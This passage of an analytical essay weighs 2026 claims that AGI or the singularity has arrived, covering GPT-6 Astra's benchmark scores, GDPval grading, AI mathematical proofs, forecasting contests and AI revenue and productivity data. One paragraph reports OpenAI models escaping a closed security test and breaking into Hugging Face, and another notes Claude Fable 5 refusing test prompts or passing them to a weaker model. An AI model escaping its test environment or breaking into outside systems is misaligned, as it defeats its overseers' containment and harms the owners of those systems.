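With 300 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is about 95%. If a laboratory or a proof checker can identify the right answer, speed has turned a poor reasoner into an excellent one. If nobody can identify it, the model has to choose blindly, and its chance of being right is still about 1%. Speed therefore helps most with well-specified tasks, and much less with deciding which product to launch or whom to trust.

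Smith speculates that AI may never become much better than thoughtful people at taste, judgement and intuition, because humans may already be close to the limit of what is possible. He writes that Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when recommending a place for lunch. Bostrom's list of fields includes general wisdom and social skills, so if Smith is right, AI might never become superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, however powerful it became.

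Smith would reply that this is the wrong threshold. Humans took over the planet even though some animals outperform them at particular mental tasks, so an AI system doesn't have to outperform humans at everything to dominate. This is a good reason to worry about systems that fall short of Bostrom's threshold, but it doesn't show that today's systems have passed it.

He also concedes that present systems lack permanent autonomy and long-term memory. The lack of memory limits AI even in ordinary office work. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom compares current AI to a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". An AI may have more legal knowledge than any lawyer but no record of what a client told it last month, unless someone has stored the conversation and supplies it again.

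The physicist on Noahpinion traces this to catastrophic forgetting. New training data quickly overwrites what a model learned before, so developers have to schedule its training carefully and can't let it learn as it works. Another reader asked why the physicist was still working at all, since a scientist could surely tell a superintelligent AI to do the job.

Another commenter on Smith's essay notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tends to avoid the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" and to speak instead of powerful AI or particular capacities. The commenter guesses that the usual terms rest on a false assumption, that there is a class of problems such that a system able to solve one of them can solve them all. If that assumption is false, we should expect AI capability to be jagged.

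### The singularity claims of the summer

In May 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk later wrote on X that the singularity had arrived, and a few weeks after that, on 25 July, Sam Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity".

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter discuss the term "singularity" in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined it in 1993 as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and starts to improve itself, so rapidly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. A claim that the singularity has arrived is about how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is, so it needs more evidence than a claim that AGI has arrived.

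As evidence, Musk pointed to the current abilities of AI systems, which had solved open mathematical problems and hacked into outside computers. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a closed security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the escape showed OpenAI's incompetence at isolating its tests and had nothing to do with superintelligence. Even if Crowcroft underrates the skill involved, a break-in doesn't show that a system is improving itself.

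Riemer and Peter argue that today's models can't improve themselves. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face therefore learned nothing from doing so. A better model requires another training run, with human-curated data and tens of thousands of chips.

Riemer and Peter are right about a single model, but a company can also make progress by using one model to help build the next. They accept that models generate training data and write code, but stress that people start every round. People were still in charge at Anthropic in November, when METR concluded that AI's help probably explained most of the recent speed-up there. AI can evidently help speed up progress without running the process. Roughly doubling the pace is still far from the loss of prediction and control that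 Vinge described.

Seth warns against judging progress by how steep it feels, because an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind. If a system's ability doubles every four months, it will be eight times as great in a year and was an eighth as great a year ago, whatever the date. A sense that progress is suddenly taking off is therefore no evidence of a turning point. A shrinking doubling time would be better evidence, because the doubling time of a simple exponential is constant.

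Riemer and Peter also object to the word "exceeds". They argue that humans are living bodies with needs, that models are not, and that no single scale measures both. AI far outdoes people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a good argument against ranking minds by one number, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require one, because we can compare AI with people one field at a time. A system that greatly exceeded us in virtually every field would be superintelligent even if we couldn't combine the results into one score.

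### Brockman, Huang and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later see the model as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

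A reporter asked whether this was an official announcement. According to Huxiu, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea. The agreement had once included a clause that would take effect when AGI arrived, but the companies had since replaced it with a fixed term, so OpenAI could now use the word "AGI" without contractual consequences.

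Brockman emphasised Astra's ability to operate a computer. It could fill out forms and move through spreadsheets and web pages, often at superhuman speed. This emphasis is sensible, since so much office work is done on a computer. But the ability was far from complete. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He didn't define AGI and gave no argument beyond the existence of Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, had already reported in March that Huang considered AGI achieved, and if Huang was right then, AGI arrived before Astra.

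The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang's post also credited the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, and promised 400,000 more. Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". One admirer, the head of a cryptocurrency company, described Huang as the "most credible referee", according to Fortune (2026). However, Nvidia had a financial stake in OpenAI, having invested $30 billion in the company in February.

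### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which holds conferences and publishes a journal on AGI, compared Astra with the tests researchers had suggested over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

The proposals set very different tasks. In the Turing test, a machine only has to converse like a human. The Lovelace test requires it to create something its designers can't explain. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, which Astra couldn't attempt on its own because it has no body. The AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing and Lovelace tests, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the other abilities.

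The comparison also shows why the achievements of different systems should not be combined. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalize and check it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on Astra's own abilities.

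Astra's most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from what Astra could carry over from one move to the next. The program that runs a game sends the model a series of requests. In the standard set-up, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote and had to work out again whatever they left out. In the other set-up, an adapter for OpenAI's models preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that the model could reuse its earlier work.

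| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra effort helped Astra a great deal when it had only its notes, but hardly at all when it kept its reasoning. This suggests that the games were well within its ability, and that it lost most of its points by losing track of what it had already worked out.

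The higher score is better for comparing Astra with people, because a human player remembers the last move. The lower score is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions.

Neither set-up gave Astra a lasting memory, so although it learned quickly within each task, it started the next one from scratch. It invented its own shorthand for the rules of a game, but Huxiu notes that it didn't keep the shorthand afterwards and couldn't build on it in later tasks.

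The result weakens the old objection that AI can't learn from a few examples. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a collection of small games covers few of those skills. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

### Disputes about evidence and disputes about the word

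Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, gave a similar answer in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Walsh thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence. He is confident that people can find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but not Chen and colleagues' weaker claim about "almost all" cognitive tasks.

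Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, objects to the concept of AGI itself. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that works autonomously and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Johnson points out that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. She argues that without a stable definition, a high score on a test shows only that the system does well on that test.

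Gary Marcus made both kinds of objection, complaining that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). Marcus's own standard comes from a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, for which they drew up ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without invented cases, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

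Forrester, which advises companies on technology, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had earlier helped Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult, but hardly any adult could do two of the ten tasks that he and Brundage listed, let alone eight. The list does look closer to a test of superintelligence than of AGI. But they wrote it before Astra existed, so Marcus didn't make his test harder in response to Astra. He has endorsed two standards, and a system could meet the lower one without meeting the higher.

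We can tell what an objection is about by asking what would answer it:

| Objection | Raised by | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unreliable outside familiar tests | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Consistent success at realistic, unfamiliar work |
| Astra fails at things a child can do | Walsh | A thorough search that finds no such failures |
| AI can't do eight of the ten tasks | Marcus | Expert-level results on eight of them |
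| AGI has no stable definition | Rebecca Johnson | Agreement on a definition |
| "AGI" suggests much more than broad competence | *Turing cycles* | A different word |
| Good output doesn't show real intelligence | Feser | Nothing a model could do |

The first three objections concern evidence, and better systems could overcome them. The others concern terminology, or what "intelligence" refers to, and would remain even if everyone agreed about what AI can do. Huxiu tries to connect the two kinds, arguing that so much disagreement is a sign that AGI hasn't arrived. That argument works only for the strictest definitions, under which AGI could do everything people can do and there would be much less to dispute. A system could meet a looser definition and still fail in ways that would leave people disagreeing.

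### Who benefits

Nvidia and Crusoe gain if investors believe their chips and buildings produced AGI. OpenAI gains if customers believe AGI has arrived, although Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Musk, like Altman, has an AI business to promote.

The sceptics have interests too, usually smaller ones. Marcus, who has written six books about AI and cognitive science, has built much of his public reputation on criticising the industry's claims. Riemer and Peter direct Sydney Executive Plus, which teaches business leaders about AI, and they conclude in their article that our greatest need is education. Smith and Marcus both write newsletters, where a confident verdict attracts more readers than a hesitant one.

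None of this shows who is right, but it makes some statements more informative than others. ARC Prize had reason to welcome the attention when Astra nearly completed its benchmark, but it still declined to call the model AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. That advice could reduce his employer's sales, though warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises its capability.

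## How the systems compare with human experts (2025 to 2026)

Schrittwieser forecast that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. Whether he was right depends on what counts as a match. Suppose a firm gives the same tax returns to an AI and an experienced accountant. The AI matches the accountant on average if reviewers prefer its returns about half the time. It matches the accountant on every task if it does every kind of return at least as well, including unusual ones. It matches the accountant consistently if its worst returns are no worse than the accountant's.

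An AI can be far ahead of experts by one of these standards and far behind by another. If it prepares 19 out of 20 tax returns better than an accountant but invents a deduction on the last one, it easily wins on average, though the firm may still prefer the accountant. Most comparisons of AI with experts measure only the average.

### GDPval and professional work

*GDPval*, from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), makes the broadest comparison, testing models on the work of 44 occupations. These come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the paper selects the mostly computer-based occupations whose workers earn the most in total. Workers in all 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

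Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, which appears in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a touring band's sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone and loudspeaker, with numbered lists of what plugs in where. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks.

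For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's. They saw the request and ranked the unlabelled results. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as the human's or better 47.6% of the time. Claude was strongest on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on following instructions and calculating correctly. Graders rated GPT-5's work better than the human's in 39% of comparisons, compared with 12.5% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

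When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by trying the model first, checking the result, and redoing the task if the result wasn't good enough:

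time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate, and H is the time the expert needs without AI. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took less than five minutes, about 90 times faster than the expert. But its win rate was 39%, so the whole process takes about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. Even if GPT-5 won every time, the process would be only about 3.6 times faster, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing the work.

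These tasks are well specified. The request supplies the full context, the model can't ask questions, and nothing depends on colleagues, private data or a company's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. Models also did worse on longer tasks.

Still, no simple program can score a stage plan or a sales presentation, and the graders considered style and relevance as well as accuracy. Progress on GDPval is therefore some evidence against Newport's worry that training mainly improves results a program can check.

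### From human graders to AI graders

Scores rose quickly over the following months. *After Automation* (2026), an essay from the media and software company Every, reported that the best models scored about 85% on GDPval by May. In July, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that graders preferred a human answer over Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

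By then, however, the graders were AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval in which a rotating panel of leading models judges the work. It reports the results as Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In June it set human work at 1000, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1818. On the usual Elo formula, the chance that a judge prefers the human's work is

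P = 1 / (1 + 10^((1818 − 1000) / 400)) ≈ 0.9%

For GPT-5.5, which scored 1531, the chance is about 4.5%. These figures are estimates from a curve fitted to many comparisons, not counts of wins, but they agree with Wiblin's report.

We can't compare the 5% directly with the 2025 results, partly because human experts often disagree with each other. In the original study, two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair is better, and that each expert independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so e² + (1 − e)² = 0.71, which makes e about 18%. With these graders, a model whose work was better every time would still lose about 18% of its comparisons. Experts would presumably make fewer mistakes if the difference in quality were larger, but a human panel might well have given Fable 5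 a narrower win.

AI graders can also be wrong in the same direction. RAND, a research institute, warns that they are biased and often depart from experts' judgement, particularly in specialised fields. For example, a model may favour its own writing. Artificial Analysis uses AI judges from three companies on a related test of office work to reduce this problem. This doesn't correct a bias that all the models share, such as favouring a tidy layout over a correct but plain answer. OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time in 2025, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other, but it could still consistently favour AI work.

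Wiblin replies that less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human work, so the models must have improved a lot. That is a good argument, but the graders and the test had also changed in the meantime. In June the test gave models up to 250 steps per task instead of 100.

The name "Claude Fable 5" also covers more than one model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This makes little difference here, because Opus 4.8 alone scored 1638, also far above the human level.

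By November, Artificial Analysis had anchored its scale to a DeepSeek model instead of human work. The top three models, from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, were within ten points of each other. The scale is now useful for choosing between models, but it no longer measures how far they are from people.

### Mathematics

GDPval compares AI with experienced professionals on work they already know how to do. In mathematics, AI has solved problems that no expert had been able to solve. Three results from 2026 needed quite different amounts of human help.

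In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that if we place points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to Wiblin, the model listed the possible ways to disprove this and worked through them, abandoning dead ends until only one approach was left. It was a general-purpose model and used no mathematical software.

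People had posed the problem and published all the ingredients of the proof in the mathematical literature. Nine outside mathematicians then verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Wiblin reports two explanations from mathematicians for why no person had found the proof first. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few had tried to disprove it. The proof also uses a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem would have known. The model's advantage was therefore partly breadth of knowledge and partly persistence with an approach that experts thought hopeless.

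By July, people working with Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near a given point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomial formulas can always undo the map. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

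A counterexample of this kind is easy to check. We calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted how quick the check is, but thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the example. The remaining human work was mostly to understand it.

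Human help was most visible in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, guided Claude's approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

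We therefore can't tell from this result whether Claude would have found the proof without an expert to choose the direction. But mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so Claude did much more than experts could do alone.

On these problems, AI exceeded the best human experts. We can't estimate AI's average performance from them, because researchers don't publish a paper on every open problem a model fails to solve. Inconsistency is also less of a problem in mathematics than in most fields, because a proof checker can discard wrong attempts, while hospitals and law firms have no such checker.

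### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In chess, by contrast, human ability falls far short of what is possible, so machines have plenty of room to pull ahead.

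In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The win is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the winner of a large field usually has some luck as well as skill, and the entrants may not include the best human teams.

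A separate Metaculus comparison is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor described. It compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best AI systems. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) treats as a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points.

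The prediction has held up so far, because AI has caught up with trained humans without clearly passing them. It caught up so quickly that the prediction looks less safe than it did in 2025. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, we should expect AI to improve quickly until it reaches the level of the best people and then slow down. Two close results in a row fit that account, but they also fit a steady rise that happens to be crossing the human level now. A few more seasons should show which is right.

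Schrittwieser forecast that AI would match experts, so a tie is enough to support his forecast. He and the two sceptics can all be right in this field.

### Where experts stay ahead

AI does not match human experts on every task. The company Every used its own software to build a test in which an agent must rewrite, from first principles, a badly written program that keeps failing. GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100, about 30 points above Claude Opus 4.7, while a senior human engineer scores in the high 80s or low 90s. Agents usually identified the right design but then patched the old code instead of replacing it.

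Every had only two human rewrites for comparison, and the engineers had used AI themselves. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with GDPval, where AI judges put GPT-5.5 far above professionals within weeks of this result. Every's explanation for such contrasts is that a benchmark measures work on a problem that people have already defined and written down. If the problem is framed differently, a model that had nearly perfect scores can look weak again. That is a good reason not to read a GDPval score as a score for a whole occupation, although models tend to improve under the new framing too.

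Current AI systems are also weak at learning from practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game. Three leading models played the opening part up to 30 times, with access to the rulebook and their own notes, and were told that only the last fifth of the games would count. An experienced human player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. The models achieved far fewer and showed almost no improvement between games.

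The models made poor use of the practice games. The cards a player starts with can roughly double the highest possible score, so a good player would try many combinations early, but the models tried few. They also kept losing cards to avoidable attacks. A player making random moves loses 3.5 cards per round and an expert loses about 0.6, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. With an experienced player's strategy guide, the models achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, and a more detailed guide later helped them more.

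The human standard here comes from one player, and companies have since replaced all three models. GPT-6 Astra later learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, but those are short puzzles and don't test whether a model can improve at a long game over dozens of attempts.

### Best performance and worst performance

Repeated attempts also matter because a model may get something right today and wrong tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), measures this with questions that most people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team wrote three variants of each question by changing names, order or layout without making it harder. The final test has 136 of these groups of four, or 544 questions.

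Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From the number of correct answers, c, the team calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right:

chance for one question = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A version of a question scores 100% if all six answers to it are right, but 5/15, or 33%, if five are. The group's score is the product of the scores for all four versions. This is a severe standard, since a single mistake in 24 answers cuts the group's score from 100% to 33%.

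| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the strict measure. Even the weakest and strongest models in the table look almost identical when judged by their best performance, but they differ greatly in how often they avoid any mistake. A mathematician with a proof checker can rely on a model's best answer, but a company that processes invoices without checking them also has to accept the model's worst answers.

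GPT-6.2 Astra tends to fail the same questions repeatedly. If its errors were independent, its single-try score of 97.8% would give it only a 70% chance of getting 16 answers right in a row, but its actual score is much higher. However, a model that fails one version of a question often passes the others. Among the 12 best models, most groups of four versions that included any mistakes had them on only one version. A person who tests a model on one version of a task can therefore easily miss the version it fails.

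About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a riddle instead of the altered one it was given. Longer reasoning helps much more with rules and symbols than with vision. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its strict score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

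This test doesn't show that AI is less reliable than people. Four people attempted each original question without tools, and they answered 90.8% correctly on the questions kept in the test. The best models scored higher on single tries, even though the team had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody asked the people to answer each question 16 times, but if their mistakes were random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time.

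The team also selected questions that earlier models had sometimes failed, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. But the test does show that people and models fail at different things. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and were among the best at counting objects, where the models were weak. This makes AI's mistakes hard for a colleague to anticipate, because a person who can prove a theorem can nearly always count objects correctly.

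### Did AI reach expert level by the end of 2026?

Schrittwieser's forecast almost certainly came true, on average, for self-contained computer work. It required only a small improvement after he made it, since human graders had already rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as equal to or better than the human experts' 47.6% of the time. By mid-2026, AI graders preferred the best models' work to the experts' by more than 19 to one. On this reading, the forecast would be wrong only if those graders were so biased that expert graders would still choose the human's work more than half the time. That much bias is hard to believe, particularly as earlier AI graders had favoured the humans. A new round of blind grading by professionals would remove the remaining doubt.

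AI hasn't matched experts on every task, as the failing program and the board game show, but no single human expert could either. A fairer comparison is between AI and an expert on every task within one occupation. GDPval doesn't allow that comparison because it leaves out the parts of each job that involve colleagues, unwritten knowledge or working out what the task is. Longer tests suggest that AI still doesn't match experts in most office jobs. Wiblin reports that Fable fully completed only about 3% of the tasks in a set of month-long office projects.

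Judging whether AI matches experts consistently is harder, because it requires giving professionals and models the same work repeatedly and comparing their worst results. Serious failures matter most. An employee who finished one piece of work a day and got one in a hundred catastrophically wrong would cause two or three disasters a year and would probably lose the job. Given the known failures, it is too early to claim that AI is as reliable as experts, but its consistency is improving quickly. On the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra, from September, fell 16.6 points short of a perfect score, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was 7.6 points short.

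Schrittwieser based his forecast on GDPval, which measures averages, and he referred to "many industries" rather than all. The fairest reading is therefore that he meant parity on average, in which case he was right.

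## What the systems add to real work (2026)

If AI does self-contained office work as well as a professional, employers should be willing to pay for it, and they are paying a great deal. It is harder to tell how much more work they get done with it. The best evidence comes from software, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools log every step of their work.

### What customers pay

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The quarterly figures come from Kai Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, and from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*:

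| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | Not given |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Not given |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

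Selling at a loss doesn't seem to explain why Anthropic's customers buy so much. Wiblin estimates that the company charges more than twice what it costs to answer a prompt. Anthropic as a whole made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, which it blames mainly on expensive short-term rental of computing power. OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

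Wiblin thinks these sums refute the claim that AI is useless, since it is hard to persuade people to spend tens of billions of dollars on something that does nothing for them. He also notes that the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, although much better chips were on sale by then.

He is right that revenue rules out uselessness, but it is a poor measure of how useful AI is. Companies pay for what they expect to gain, and those expectations can be wrong. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Revenue can also understate the benefit. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, but the lower prices didn't reduce what customers got.

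Revenue is an even worse guide to the future. In July Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing at an annualised rate of 8,400%, and that on this trend it would equal current world GDP in early 2028. He did so to show how extreme the trend was. In May the company's run rate (roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) was $47 billion. Growth at 8,400% would have taken it to about $300 billion by the end of October, but the actual figure was about $81 billion (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

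Anthropic's run rate rose by about 14% in October. Three such months in a row would compound to 48% growth, the same pace as in the third quarter. These figures don't yet suggest that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation, a possibility Williams raises. But one strong month can inflate a run rate, and Ehsan notes that Anthropic warns in its own filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

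### Measuring what programmers produce

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps is to time people with and without it. METR's follow-up to its 2025 trial found that AI probably saved time, but the margins of error included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, puts the overall speed-up at 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

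METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable, partly because many developers now run several agents at once. For example, a programmer who takes an hour to do a task alone might supervise three agents that each finish a task in 90 minutes. Each task then takes 50% longer, but the programmer finishes all three in half the time they would take alone. METR also found that some people did different kinds of task with AI, and that one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

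We can avoid the timing problem by counting finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a shared program, which a colleague usually reviews before they are added. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

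The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like that gives people a reason to split the same work into smaller pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its former level as they used it more. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once. Better models or some other change at the company may have caused it, so AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

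The gains were very uneven. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down on large, mature projects.

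The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. This is a crude check, because people can leave insecure or badly organised code in place for years. The company's number of pull requests tripled, but its pool of reviewers grew by only half. As AI reviewers took over more of the work, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%.

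Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while each developer's output rose about 1.7-fold. The spending can still be worthwhile, since $856 is small next to an engineer's monthly salary, but AI companies' revenue can grow much faster than their customers' output. The company had no limits on AI spending and many new projects, which is close to an ideal case, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

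### From writing code to releasing software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the stages between a pull request and a finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

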